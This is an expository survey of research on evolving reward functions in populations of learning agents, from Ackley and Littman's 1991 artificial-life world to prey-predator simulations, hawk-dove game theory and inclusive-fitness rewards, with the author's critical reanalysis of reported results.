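A reward search stops when the experimenter finds a winning reward, but in a population that breeds by itself, rewards can go on changing for as long as the population survives. David Ackley and Michael Littman published an influential simulation of such a population in 1991, 18 years before Singh and colleagues formulated the optimal reward problem.

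### An inherited sense of better and worse

Ackley and Littman's agents live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, trees to hide in and walls to bump into. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, explain that each agent has two small neural networks. The evaluation network receives what the agent can see and the state of its body, and outputs a single number rating the situation. The action network receives the same information and outputs a move in one of four directions. An agent's genes hold the weights of the evaluation network, which stay fixed for life, and the starting weights of the action network, which learning then changes.

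The agent's reward is the change in its own evaluation from one step to the next:

r = E(now) − E(one step ago)

If the evaluation network gives higher numbers near plants, a step towards a plant brings a positive reward. *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) rebuilds this world and describes how the learning works. After a positive reward, the agent makes its last move more likely. It repeats this adjustment up to 20 times, but stops once a new random draw from the action network produces the same move. After a negative reward, it makes the move less likely in the same way, stopping once a draw produces a different move.

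This reward has the same form as potential-based shaping with a discount factor of 1 and no task reward underneath, so the changes cancel over a whole life. For an agent maximising the total, only how its life ended would matter. Ackley and Littman's agents avoid this problem because they strengthen or weaken only the move they have just made, so they learn moves that raise the evaluation network's output.

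The inherited evaluation is useful because an agent dies only once, and its death does not reveal which move was the mistake. In the book *Out of Control*, Ackley describes looking for the least informative teacher possible and settling on death. The review *Learning and evolution* adds that an agent's senses supply information throughout its life, but this information indicates only very indirectly how well the agent is doing. Evolution may be able to turn it into a reward signal. Agents with worse evaluation networks tended to die earlier, so later agents can inherit a good one, which gives them feedback at every step.

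These agents have no hand-written fitness function. An agent with enough stored energy can reproduce, either by copying its genes with some mutation or by mixing them with those of a nearby agent. An agent that runs out of energy or meets a carnivore may die.

### Learning, evolution and both together

Ackley and Littman compared populations by roughly how long they lasted before dying out. Mitchell and Forrest report that populations that both learned and evolved lasted longest, those that only learned lasted nearly as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner.

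Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo complain that the original paper has no confidence intervals or statistical tests, and that it leaves out the learning rates. They ran the comparison again with 4,000 trials for each kind of agent, stopping every trial at 2,000 steps:

| Kind of agent | Average time to extinction (steps, at most 2,000) | Trials with survivors at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 479 |
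| Learning only | 1,015 | 347 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | 133 |
| Random walk | 864 | 132 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 92 |

Evolution added only about 60 steps to what learning achieved, and evolution alone did slightly worse than wandering at random. The trials were probably too short for selection to have much effect, since some of the effects Ackley and Littman described appeared only after more than three million steps. The design of the learner mattered more over this short period. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of if-then rules, populations that only learned averaged 1,149 steps, more than neural networks with both learning and evolution.

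The success of learning alone is surprising, because without evolution the agents' goals are random. The way success is measured may partly explain it. A population is extinct only when its last member dies, so a few agents that happen to have sensible goals, and learn to pursue them, can keep a trial going for a long time.

The genes provide better evidence that inherited goals mattered. In the early generations of Ackley and Littman's runs, the genes that made being near food count as good stayed much the same across the population, while the genes for the starting action weights varied. Mutations that spoiled the evaluation of food were presumably harmful, so selection removed them. Later, the evaluation genes varied and the action genes stayed constant.

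Ackley and Littman interpret this as a case of the Baldwin effect, in which a behaviour that animals first had to learn becomes innate through ordinary selection. At first, agents needed the right goal to learn to approach food. Mutations gradually produced newborns that approached food without learning. Agents then had little need for the goal, so mutations could damage it without harming them. In a related effect, which Ackley and Littman call shielding, a good inherited action network protects a bad evaluation network from selection. Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analysed the Baldwin effect in this world or measured its strength. If the interpretation is right, a reward can be an adaptation for many generations and then decay once the behaviour it helped agents learn becomes innate.

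*Out of Control* describes a further experiment, in which Ackley noticed that his evolved agents had failed to use some of the resources around them and edited their genes so that they would. The edited agents did better as individuals than any before them, but their populations were always smaller, and he doubted that they would last more than 300 generations. A search that scored agents individually would have chosen the edited genes.

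Selection among neighbours favours whichever genes leave more copies, whatever the effect on population size. The book therefore gives evolution too much credit when it concludes that evolved genes suit the species and hand-edited ones suit the individual. The hand-edited genes might well have taken over if Ackley had released both kinds of agent into the same world.

### Robots that exchange genes when they meet

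In embodied evolution, robots that share a space pass on their genes when they meet. Uchibe and Doya (2008), in *Finding intrinsic rewards by embodied evolution and constrained reinforcement learning*, used this method to evolve rewards in three physical 22-centimetre robots called Cyber Rodents. The robots drove around a 6-by-5-metre field with four obstacles and many battery packs, and mated by exchanging genes over an infrared link.

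The robots had two sets of rewards. The extrinsic rewards, for avoiding collisions, recharging and mating, were fixed and the same for every robot. Each robot had to keep these at an acceptable average level while maximising an intrinsic reward, which evolved. The robots ended up with intrinsic rewards for seeing battery packs and other robots, which encouraged them to approach both. All three robots were foraging successfully after about 130 minutes. The extrinsic constraints were essential, because a robot that maximised only its intrinsic reward just wandered about.

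In an earlier version, Uchibe and Doya (2007) let an agent mate if it satisfied some of its constraints. The genetic changes that followed depended on fitness values, so evolution was still guided by an explicit score rather than by births and deaths alone.

Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2008), in *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning*, evolved potential-based rewards together with learning settings such as the learning rate and discount factor. They tested the method on a standard simulated task, driving an underpowered car up a hill, and transferred rewards evolved in simulation to a foraging robot. For a given discount factor, potential-based rewards could speed up learning but not give the agents a new goal.

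Elfwing and colleagues' 2011 system, described earlier as a borderline case, used energy in place of the written score. When two agents mated, each one's chance of producing offspring depended on its energy at that moment. The researchers compared this in simulation with ordinary centralised selection, then transferred the results to two real robots.

Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) point out that if agents decide when to mate, learning can lead them to reproduce very often or hardly at all. For example, an agent rewarded only for gaining energy has a reason to avoid mating if mating uses energy. The designer must then either reward reproduction directly or wait for agents to evolve a preference for it.

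### Energy, death and birth

Kanagawa and Doya's 2024 simulation avoids this difficulty because giving birth is not an action. It happens to an agent with a probability that depends on its energy. A run starts with 50 agents in a walled arena, each holding 20 units of energy. At every step an agent chooses how hard to drive the motors on its left and right sides, and its energy then changes by:

food items eaten − 0.001 − 0.00002 × |a|

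The 0.001 is the energy an agent uses each step just to stay alive, and |a| is the overall strength of its motor output, which can reach about 113. One food item therefore sustains a motionless agent for 1,000 steps, or an agent at full power for about 300.

The risk of dying at each step is the sum of a part that falls as energy rises and a part that grows exponentially with age:

κ / (1 + α exp(β × energy)) + 0.0000002 × exp(0.000004 × age)

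If only the age term applied, about 7% of agents would reach a million steps, which fits the maximum lifetime that Kanagawa and Doya expected. One of the printed constants for the energy term (κ = 0.01, α = 0.02, β = 0.2) is probably a misprint. With these constants, a founder with 20 units of energy would have almost a 0.5% risk of dying at every step, so most founders would die within a few hundred steps, before their first round of learning. Yet none of ten test populations died out with the standard settings.

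The birth formula also appears to contain a slip. As printed, the chance of giving birth at each step is 0.0004 / (1 + exp(0.1 × energy)), which would make the best-fed agents the least likely to breed. The text states that births become more likely as energy rises, so the exponent should presumably have a minus sign:

chance of birth = 0.0004 / (1 + exp(−0.1 × energy))

With this correction, the chance is 0.02% per step at zero energy, 0.035% at 20 units and never more than 0.04%. Even unlimited food can only double an agent's birth rate. Most of the reproductive benefit of eating must therefore come from staying alive longer, which gives the agent more chances to breed.

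A parent gives 40% of its energy to its child. The newborn's policy starts out random and the learning algorithm updates it only once every 1,024 steps, so the child has to survive at first on what its parent gave it. A parent with 30 units gives 12, which last the child about 3,700 steps if it constantly drives both motors at full power, and up to 12,000 if it sits still. This energy partly makes up for the child's lack of inherited skill by giving it time for at least three updates before it has to feed itself.

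### Two inherited weights

The reward at each step is:

r = w_food × (food items eaten) + 0.01 × w_act × |a|

An agent inherits the two weights, w_food and w_act, and keeps them for life. A negative w_act makes effort unpleasant, which Kanagawa and Doya compare to fatigue. They included the factor of 0.01 because an agent drives its motors at every step but eats only occasionally.

Even with this factor, the action weight has a strong influence. With w_food at 4 and w_act at 1, a meal brings a reward of 4, while driving at full power brings 1.13 per step, so four steps of driving bring more reward than a meal. Only the ratio of the two weights affects which policy is best, because doubling both leaves every comparison between policies the same. A large food weight therefore keeps the action weight from dominating.

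At birth, each weight changes by a random amount from a Cauchy distribution, which resembles a bell curve but has much heavier tails. Half of the changes are smaller than 0.02, yet about one in 79 is larger than 1. A bell curve with the same middle half would practically never produce a change that large. The founders' weights are all close to zero, but these rare large changes let a lineage reach quite different rewards within a few hundred generations. They can also change weights a lot without any selection. The simulation limits each weight to between −10 and 10.

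### Agreement on food but not on effort

Kanagawa and Doya ran the standard version five times for about ten million steps each, or 300 to 400 generations. The population usually stayed between 130 and 150. They then examined the weights of the last 5,000 agents in each run.

Nearly all the food weights were positive, and most were above 4. Mutation without selection produced a different pattern. A liking for food had evolved from random starting points, under rules that did not refer to reward.

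The action weights ended slightly negative in three runs, as one would expect if saving energy helps. In the other two they were strongly positive, which rewarded agents for effort itself. Kanagawa and Doya found the positive weights surprising because such agents waste energy. They suggest that rewarding effort helps newborns, which have not yet eaten anything and would otherwise have no reason to move, but hinders agents that have learned to forage. A reward that changed with age might avoid this conflict, but an agent's weights never change in this simulation.

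The arrangement of the food may also explain why the agents find effort rewarding. Food reappears at random places throughout the arena, and an agent eats it by touching it with its front. An agent that moves vigorously will therefore run into some food even without looking for it.

### Scarce food, plentiful food and moving food

Kanagawa and Doya tested whether food availability changes which rewards evolve. In some runs, they varied the size of the arena while keeping the food supply the same. In others, they clustered the food around either the middle of the arena or a corner. The corner cluster moved to the next corner after agents had eaten 1,000 items.

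| Arena | Average life (steps) | Food eaten per step | Food weights | Action weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 120,668 | 0.0045 | Slightly positive, rarely large | No clear tendency |
| Standard | 6,310 | 0.001 | Strongly positive | Strongly positive in two runs, slightly negative in three |
| Large | 5,718 | 0.0008 | Positive | Positive or negative, slightly lower than in the standard arena |
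| Food in the middle | 74,318 | 0.0039 | Hardly changed | Hardly changed |
| Food moving between corners | 6,794 | 0.00096 | Similar to standard | Mostly negative in all five runs |

The small arena has only a third more food per unit of area than the standard one, but agents there lived about 19 times as long and their rewards hardly evolved. Kanagawa and Doya attribute this to weak selection, because food was so easy to get. The birth rule suggests, more specifically, that a better reward made little difference because an agent's number of offspring depended mainly on whether there was room for them. A well-fed agent that lives 120,000 steps would have nearly 50 children if every birth succeeded, but agents in a population of steady size can average only one child each. Most births must therefore have failed for lack of space, or because the population had reached its limit of 200.

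Placing food in the middle of the arena had a similar effect. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that where an agent was born mattered more in this setting than what it found rewarding. Children appear close to their parents, so a family that starts near the food tends to stay near it, whatever its rewards.

The moving food gives the cleanest comparison, because agents lived about as long and ate about as much as in the standard arena. Only the food's location differed, and the liking for effort disappeared. This makes sense if rushing around at random works when food is everywhere but not when it is concentrated in one corner. However, there were only five runs. If each had a 60% chance of ending with negative action weights, as the standard arena suggests, all five would do so by luck about 8% of the time.

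### Poor food and poison

Rewards also have to distinguish good food from bad. Two further experiments added a second kind of food, which agents could tell apart by sight and which had its own inherited reward weight. In one experiment this food was poor, yielding 0.2 units of energy instead of 1, and in the other it was poisonous and took energy away.

The paper gives two values for the loss from poison, 0.4 in its description of the environment and 0.6 in its description of the experiment. The larger loss fits the rest of the design slightly better. Kanagawa and Doya wanted the overall supply to be about the same whether the arena held poor or poisonous items. It held up to 90 normal and 30 poor items, worth 96 units in total, or up to 120 normal and 40 poisonous ones, worth 96 units if each poisonous item loses 0.6 and 104 if it loses 0.4.

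The weight on normal food became strongly positive in both experiments. The weight on poor food was sometimes positive but often negative, even though eating poor food always helps a little. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that disliking it may help agents concentrate on better food. But the weight on poison was positive in most runs, so most populations liked something that harmed them, though less than they liked normal food.

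The poison was mild enough for populations to survive this. An agent that eats everything it meets would eat about three normal items for each poisonous one, gaining 2.4 units if the poisonous item takes away 0.6. An agent that avoided the poison would gain 3 units, or 25% more, so one might expect selection to favor avoidance over hundreds of generations. Evidently it did not do so reliably, perhaps because avoiding poison is hard to learn in a short life or takes time away from eating. Kanagawa and Doya compare the varied weights on lesser foods to personal preferences, which can differ widely as long as the main reward is sound.

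### Populations that die out

In a single-agent search, a bad reward only costs computing time. In a population, too many bad rewards can end the experiment. Kanagawa and Doya raised the cost of living slightly and counted how many of ten populations died out within about a million steps:

| Basic cost per step | Cost per unit of motor output | Populations that died out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (standard) | 0.00002 (standard) | 0 of 10 |
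| 0.001 | 0.00003 | 5 of 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.00004 | 10 of 10 |
| 0.0015 | 0.00002 | 3 of 10 |
| 0.002 | 0.00002 | 9 of 10 |

The researchers chose the standard costs because populations survived them. About half of the founders disliked food, so a harsh world can kill the whole population before better weights spread. In the small arena, life was so easy that rewards hardly evolved. Strong food rewards evolved only within a fairly narrow range of conditions, which the researchers had to find by trial and error.

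### Doing without a fitness function

The designer of a fitness function for a forager has to decide how much a meal is worth relative to the effort of finding it. In this simulation, that value depends on the agent's surroundings. Effort gains an agent less when its neighbours have already eaten the nearby food, and extra energy produces no extra children when there is no space for them. The same action weight can therefore help a lineage at one time and hold it back at another, even though the rules stay the same.

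A population also produces a range of rewards, whereas a search that keeps only its best candidate produces one. The researchers could inspect the weights of all living agents at any time, and they saw that food weights converged while weights on lesser foods drifted apart. The runs do not show whether a liking for effort is as good as a mild dislike of it, because the two evolved in separate populations and never competed.

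Kanagawa and Doya expected selection to favour rewards that contribute to population growth. Ackley's edited agents give reason to doubt that this always happens, because individuals that were better at exploiting their world formed smaller populations. When food is limited, a reward can spread by helping its owner take food that a neighbour would otherwise have eaten, which need not increase the population.

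Kanagawa and Doya still did much of the design by hand. They chose the energy rules, the size of mutations and the learning algorithm. The algorithm's settings did not evolve, unlike those in the work of Elfwing and colleagues. Most importantly, they chose which events the reward could depend on. A lineage could evolve to like or dislike food and effort, but it could not evolve to like unexplored places, because the reward formula has no term for them. Agents could evolve a separate attitude to poison only because the formula gave poison its own weight.

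## When a reward's success depends on the rewards of others

In Kanagawa and Doya's foraging world, a reward for food was useful to an agent whatever rewards its neighbours had. Other rewards raise an agent's fitness only while enough of the population has different rewards. A contest over food is the simplest example.

### A contest with no best reward

Two animals reach the same food, which is worth 2 units of fitness. If one fights and the other yields, the fighter takes it all. If both yield, they share it. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser gets no food and suffers an injury that costs 4. Biologists call this the hawk-dove game. *Sampling dynamics and stable mixing in hawk-dove games* (2021) credits the usual form of the payoffs to the biologist John Maynard Smith. With these numbers, they are:

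| | Against a fighter | Against a yielder |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter | −1 | 2 |
| Yielder | 0 | 1 |

The −1 is the average of gaining 2 and losing 4.

Suppose the animals learn how to behave and inherit only how bad an injury feels. Food brings a reward equal to its fitness value, and an injury brings a penalty of w. An animal with w = 0 learns to fight every time, because fighting gets it more food whatever its opponent does. An animal with w = 40, ten times the fitness an injury actually takes away, learns to fight only when fewer than 5% of its opponents fight.

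If p is the share of fighters in the population, a fighter's average fitness per contest is 2 − 3p and a yielder's is 1 − p:

| Share of fighters | Fighter's fitness | Yielder's fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | −0.7 | 0.1 |

Fighters do better than yielders when fighters are rare and worse when they are common, which is frequency dependence in its simplest form. The two rewards are equally successful only when each makes up half the population, and selection pushes the population back towards that point from either side.

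A single-agent search cannot find this result, however long it runs, because the result is a proportion and the search returns a single optimal reward. The experimenter has to supply the opponents, and the search will return a reward for fighting if few of them fight and a reward for yielding if most do. If exactly half fight, the two rewards do equally well.

The stable proportion also doesn't maximize the population's average fitness. That average is 1 − 2p², which is 1 if every animal yields and only 0.5 at the stable mix. But a population of yielders cannot last, because a single fighter among them would gain 2 per contest while the rest gained 1.

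### Evolutionary stability

Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The logic of Animal Conflict*, gave biologists a way to describe such outcomes. Roughly, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once most of the population has adopted it, no rare mutant strategy has higher reproductive fitness. Their formal definition has two parts. Let E(J, I) be the average payoff to strategy J against strategy I. Then I is stable if, for every alternative J, one of these holds:

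- E(I, I) > E(J, I)
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J)

The first line means that a rare mutant does worse than the majority. The second covers ties, where a mutant does equally well and can become more common by drift. Once mutants often meet each other, the majority strategy must do better against mutants than mutants do against each other.

Neither pure strategy in the food contest passes. A mutant yielder among fighters gets 0 while the fighters get −1, and a mutant fighter among yielders gets 2 while the yielders get 1. A strategy of fighting half the time passes. Fighters and yielders tie against it, both averaging 0.5, so the second line applies. The mixed strategy averages −0.5 against fighters, who get −1 against each other, and 1.5 against yielders, who get 1 against each other. *Mutual Trust and Cooperation in the Evolutionary Hawks-Doves Game* (2009) describes a mix of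 this kind as the game's only evolutionarily stable strategy.

*Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* distinguishes two ways to produce the mix. Half the animals can always fight and the other half always yield, or genetically identical animals can each fight with a probability of one half. With learning, the first way requires at least two reward functions, but the second may need only one. Animals with w = 4, the true cost of injury, prefer to fight if fewer than half of their opponents do and to yield if more than half do. In a population of such learners, about half would probably fight at any given time, even though all of them had the same reward. Variety in behaviour is therefore weak evidence of variety in rewards. Economists have used proofs to study whether such an accurate reward would survive competition from less accurate ones.

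Maynard Smith and Price simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five fighting styles, with 60 points for a win and −100 for a serious injury. They concluded that Retaliator, which fights dangerously only when attacked, was stable, but it strictly fails the second part of the definition, the rule about ties. Another style, Mouse, never fights dangerously, so the two behave identically when no attackers are present, and each scores 29 against itself and against the other. Mouse can therefore spread by drift, and once it exceeds about 7% of the population, a style that occasionally launches an attack does better than Retaliator.

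Something similar could happen to rewards. A reward for hitting back has no effect on behaviour while nobody attacks, so mutations can damage it without harming the agents that carry it, as apparently happened to the evaluation genes in Ackley and Littman's world.

Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, adds that a game can have several stable strategies, and the population's starting composition then determines which one it reaches. A game with two pure strategies always has at least one stable strategy. A game with three or more may have none, and a simulated population playing such a game cycled without settling.

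These results qualify the conclusion of *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* that evolving rewards have no clear fixed point. In the food contest, the population has a definite fixed point even though no reward is best. More complicated worlds may have one fixed point, several, or none, depending on how the agents interact.

### Prey and predators that evolve together

Kanagawa and Doya studied a much more complicated case in their prey-predator simulation, first released in 2025 and revised in 2026. A predator's reward affects how well it learns to hunt, which affects which rewards help prey to survive, and the prey's rewards in turn affect how easy they are to catch. The four-part reward described earlier has this full form:

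r = w_eat × (items eaten) + 0.01 × w_act × effort + 0.1 × w_prey × (closeness of nearest visible prey) + 0.1 × w_pred × (closeness of nearest visible predator)

Effort and closeness both run from 0 to 1, and closeness is 1 on contact. If a prey animal has a w_pred of −20, a predator at a closeness of 0.5 reduces its reward by 1 at every step. A prey animal cannot learn from being eaten, so to learn avoidance it needs an inherited dislike of some warning sign, such as the sight of a predator.

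Food grows at random places, at a rate of one item every two steps. Predators are 1.4 times as wide as prey, and eat a prey animal by touching it with their mouth, which covers part of their front. Prey usually hold 10 to 20 units of energy, and a predator keeps 60% of this, so a catch gives it about 6 to 12 units. It needs 240 to 260 to breed. Otherwise, births and deaths follow much the same energy-based model as in the earlier foraging simulation.

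Kanagawa and Doya ran the standard version with five random seeds for 10.24 million steps each. The two populations rose and fell in cycles of about a million steps, with prey increasing when predators were scarce and declining when they were common. Predators, which breed much more slowly than prey, went through only 47 to 59 generations, about a tenth as many as the prey. They were also far fewer, averaging about 18 to 25 in every setting. Drift should therefore have influenced the predators' rewards much more than the prey's.

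The main measurements are easier to assess apart from the explanations that Kanagawa and Doya offer for them:

| Measured | Proposed explanation |
|---|---|
| Both species evolved strongly positive weights on eating | Food is essential to both |
| Prey evolved a liking for effort in every run, predators only in some | Moving and exploring help prey, while predators catch food less often and need to save energy |
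| Prey came to dislike seeing predators in three runs and to like it in two | In the two runs, living in groups replaced the need to avoid predators individually |
| Predators mostly came to like seeing other predators | Following another predator leads to places with more prey |
| Predators' liking for the sight of prey stayed near zero in the two runs where prey liked predators | Prey that approach predators remove the need for predators to seek them |

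The last row is the most direct sign in these five runs that one species' rewards depend on the other's, but it is based on only two of the runs.

The strangest result is that attraction to predators became the norm among prey in two runs. In both, prey also evolved a strong attraction to one another, which Kanagawa and Doya call a social reward. They propose that a group protects its members well enough that each can do without fear. This would explain the lack of fear, but not the attraction to predators. The 2025 version of the paper suggests that predators chasing prey may benefit other prey by leading them towards food. It also notes that prey see only what is in front of them, so fearing the sight of a predator gives little protection from one approaching from behind.

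### Two kinds of prey in one world

In the first run, the prey split into two lineages after about 5 million steps. One, which Kanagawa and Doya call P1, mostly liked the sight of predators. The other, P2, mostly disliked it. They compared how the two behaved from 6 million steps onwards:

| | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical reward for seeing a predator | Positive | Negative |
| Typical reward for seeing other prey | Positive | Negative |
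| Group size | Larger | Smaller, with more animals alone |
| Response to a nearby predator | Weaker turn | Sharper turn |

Turning was measured as the average difference between the forces of the left and right motors when a predator was close. The rewards had evidently produced two strategies in the same world, staying together and escaping alone. P2 came to outnumber P1 between 8 and 9 million steps. Similar splits occurred in the two runs where most prey liked predators.

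Kanagawa and Doya suggest that doing the opposite of the majority can be effective, which would help the two lineages coexist. This is plausible, and it is the same idea as in the food contest. If most prey gather in groups, a loner finds more food between the groups, and if most prey are scattered, a group may offer better protection.

Coexistence alone does not show that the mix is stable. One lineage may have been slowly replacing the other, which would also fit P2's rise. In the food contest, the evidence for a stable mix is that each type does better when rare. An equivalent test here would start some populations with 10% P1 and others with 90%, and check whether the rarer lineage grows in both.

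An experiment in the 2025 version gives stronger evidence that the best reward for prey depends on the rewards of others. Kanagawa and Doya stopped the predators' reward weights from mutating, so those weights stayed close to zero. The predators still learned during their lives, but with almost nothing to reward them, they hunted badly. The prey's weights on food and effort evolved much as before, but their social weights changed a great deal. More prey disliked predators, and most now disliked other prey. In this experiment, prey that liked predators had fewer children and were more likely to be eaten.

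The two versions differ on how fear evolves. In 2025, Kanagawa and Doya concluded that a liking for other prey came first when predators were evolving, and that fear did not evolve without it. In the revised runs, P2 combined fear of predators with a dislike of other prey. The average populations also differ between the versions, so the settings probably changed. The combinations of rewards that evolve can evidently depend on details of the simulation, and five runs are too few to show how often each would occur.

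### Stronger hunters and a dislike of eating

Kanagawa and Doya also varied the width of the predators' mouths. When predators had larger mouths, prey evolved a stronger fear of them, a stronger liking for one another and a weaker liking for food. There were also fewer prey, while the number of predators hardly changed. Kanagawa and Doya interpret this as fear and company becoming more important relative to food. When the researchers reduced the food supply instead, prey came to dislike one another more, presumably because crowding is more harmful when there is less to eat. Their fear of predators changed little.

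Predators with large mouths evolved a negative weight on eating, even though they starve without food. An agent can eat without being rewarded for it. If a predator has a weight of 20 on seeing prey and −5 on eating them, staying right beside a prey animal earns it 2 per step, so three steps of close pursuit outweigh the penalty for a meal. If its mouth is wide enough to catch almost anything it touches, pursuit alone will feed it. A predator with a small mouth has to line itself up to make a catch, and probably needs a reward for the catch itself to learn how.

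With about 20 predators and 50 generations, the negative weight on eating might instead have spread by drift. Once large mouths had made hunting easy, the exact weight may have made little difference to survival.

In one large-mouth run, the predators died out. Kanagawa and Doya excluded this run from their comparison, replaced it with another to keep the total at five, and analysed the extinction separately. The exclusion is reasonable because a dead population has no late-born members to measure, but the results for large mouths therefore describe only populations that survived. If certain predator rewards make extinction more likely, this comparison will make them look rarer than they are. A single-agent search would avoid this gap by giving the failed reward a low score.

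### Pitfalls that prey did not learn to fear

To test whether fear evolves only in response to predators that hunt, Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with stationary pitfalls. An agent that touches one loses 10 units of energy, as much as ten items of food provide. The reward has separate weights for seeing pitfalls and for seeing other agents, but no term for losing energy. Touching a pitfall therefore doesn't directly lower an agent's reward, and an inherited dislike of the sight of pitfalls would be the obvious way for it to learn to avoid them.

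No dislike of pits evolved. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that active hunting may be an important cause of fear, but the 2025 version contains evidence for a different explanation. In its pitfall experiment, more than 80% of agents died by crashing into pits, yet agents that liked pits had more children. Food grew everywhere, but agents crowded into the safe areas and ate the food there, so uneaten food built up around the pits. Liking the sight of a pit led agents to that food, and the benefit evidently outweighed the danger.

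If that explanation is right, prey liked pits because of what their neighbours did. An agent alone in the same arena would find no more food near a pit than elsewhere, and would have good reason to stay away. A single-agent search might therefore produce a fear of pits instead of the attraction that evolved in this population.

The experiment also changed several things at once, because pits, unlike predators, do not move, do not always kill, and do not respond to how the prey behave. One could separate these effects by adding hazards that wander without hunting, or by spreading the food so that none builds up around the pits.

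### Selecting rewards by how the group does

In the food contest, every animal would be better off if all had rewards that led them to yield, but selection on individuals cannot keep the population in that state. Selection between groups might, if groups of yielders left more descendants than groups of fighters. Biologists once commonly explained restrained fighting this way, by its benefit to the species. Maynard Smith and Price objected that group selection probably works only in rather special circumstances, and that restraint can also benefit the individual.

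In 2018, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior*, created such circumstances on purpose. The work appeared at a conference the following year. They used two games in which five players collect apples for 1,000 steps:

- In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if a separate body of water is clean. It fills with waste, and a player who goes to clean it earns nothing while doing so.
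- In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby. If players strip an area completely, nothing grows there again.

Players can also tag one another, which costs the tagger 1 point and the target 50.

Each player's reward was the points it earned plus an intrinsic reward, which a small neural network with 14 parameters computed from the points each of the five players had recently earned. Depending on these parameters, other players' success could raise a player's intrinsic reward, lower it or leave it unchanged. The program evolved these networks alongside a population of 50 policies. It copied successful policies with everything they had learned, so the copies started out skilled, unlike Kanagawa and Doya's newborns.

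Wang and colleagues compared three arrangements. In the simplest, each policy had its own reward network, and the program selected the pair by the player's individual points. The second grouped the most cooperative players together. In the third, all five players in an episode shared one reward network, and the program selected reward networks by the group's total points and policies by individual points.

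| Reward | Grouping | Points in Cleanup | Points in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points only | Random | About 0 | About 400 |
| Own points only | Cooperators together | No better | No better |
| Individual reward networks | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| Individual reward networks | Cooperators together | Very high | Very high |
| Shared reward network | Random | Very high | Very high |

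The 400 points in Harvest are what a group gets if everyone collects apples as fast as possible.

An example with invented numbers shows why individual selection failed. Suppose each player who cleans produces 10 extra apples, which the five players share equally, but gives up 5 apples it could have collected in that time. A cleaner gains 2 apples from its own work and loses 5, so it ends up 3 worse off, while the group gains 5. Under random grouping, cleaners and free-riders benefit equally, on average, from other players' cleaning, so any reward that leads its owner to clean lowers that owner's score, and selection removes it. Yet if all five cleaned, each would be 5 apples better off than if none did.

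Grouping cooperators together changes the comparison, because cleaners then mostly share apples with other cleaners. Grouping had no effect on players rewarded only for their own points, probably because there were hardly any cooperators among them to group.

A shared reward network solves the problem in another way, because all five players in an episode have the same reward and none can have a more selfish one and exploit the others. A reward that encourages cleaning gets all five to clean, and is scored on the whole group's gain. Selection on the policies still somewhat favours free-riding, since the program scores each policy on its own points. But each policy keeps learning from whichever reward network it is given, and that learning was evidently strong enough to maintain cooperation.

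The evolved networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, it was apparently enough for players to find others' success rewarding. In Harvest, the network developed two large weights of opposite sign, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a more complex preference that also keeps others from taking too many apples. A version of the network that used the points players expected to earn, rather than those they had recently earned, was less stable and generally did worse, probably because players first had to learn to make good predictions.

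This is still a useful demonstration that the level of selection can determine which rewards evolve, but it is weaker evidence that such rewards would arise without a designer. The program forced all members of a group to share a reward and gave every player perfect knowledge of the others' points. It also constantly re-paired policies with rewards, which, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, does not match the standard theory of selection at several levels. They compare the shared network to a cultural norm that spreads when the groups that hold it do well, but they did not test whether a norm could spread that way among players free to ignore it.

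### Putting relatives into the reward

Selection can also favour helping relatives, since they are likely to carry copies of the same genes. An agent's inclusive fitness counts its effects on relatives as well as on itself, weighted by how closely they are related. Two research groups have written this weighting into the reward by hand instead of letting it evolve.

In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, an agent's reward at each step is the sum of its kinship with every living agent, itself included. Kinship is the fraction of genes that two agents share. An agent with two genetically identical relatives and ten that share half its genes therefore receives 1 + 2 + 5 = 8. When an agent dies, it receives a final reward for the copies of its genes expected to survive it, with later survival counting for less. The reward function never changes, so there is no need for a slow outer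 loop to evolve it. According to the paper, such a reward can exist only in a simulation, where someone outside the world can provide it.

The first test used a 50 by 50 grid with five founders, whose descendants were exact copies of them. Agents gathered food and could attack their neighbours, and an agent that killed another took half its food. During training, the agents first learned to survive, then to reproduce, and then to spare their relatives. Finally, old agents that could no longer breed began to let younger relatives eat them, which passed on their food. When the researchers blocked attacks within one family at this stage, that family shrank. Earlier in training, the same block made the family grow, apparently because the agents had not yet learned to direct their attacks usefully.

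Policies trained this way also drove rival families trained with CMA-ES to extinction when they shared a world, though CMA-ES was not designed for opponents that keep changing. In a second world, agents had 32 genes and two parents, which allowed intermediate degrees of kinship. The survival of the founders' genes improved with training there too, but all the agents used one policy and there was no comparison with CMA-ES.

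Neither world had mutation, and the genes did not encode any part of the reward. The experiments show what agents can learn when given a reward for the survival of their relatives, but they cannot show that selection would produce such a reward, because all agents had the same reward function.

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, use a similar idea in simpler games. Each agent receives its own payoff plus each partner's payoff multiplied by h, the fraction of genes they share. Suppose cooperating costs an agent c and gives its partner b. Cooperation then changes the agent's reward by:

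hb − c

Helping is worthwhile if hb is greater than c, where h is the fraction of genes the two agents share, b is the benefit to the partner and c is the cost to the helper. This matches Hamilton's rule, the standard result in biology for when selection favours helping a relative. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, an agent gains 0.5 by helping a partner that shares three quarters of its genes, and loses 0.5 by helping one that shares a quarter.

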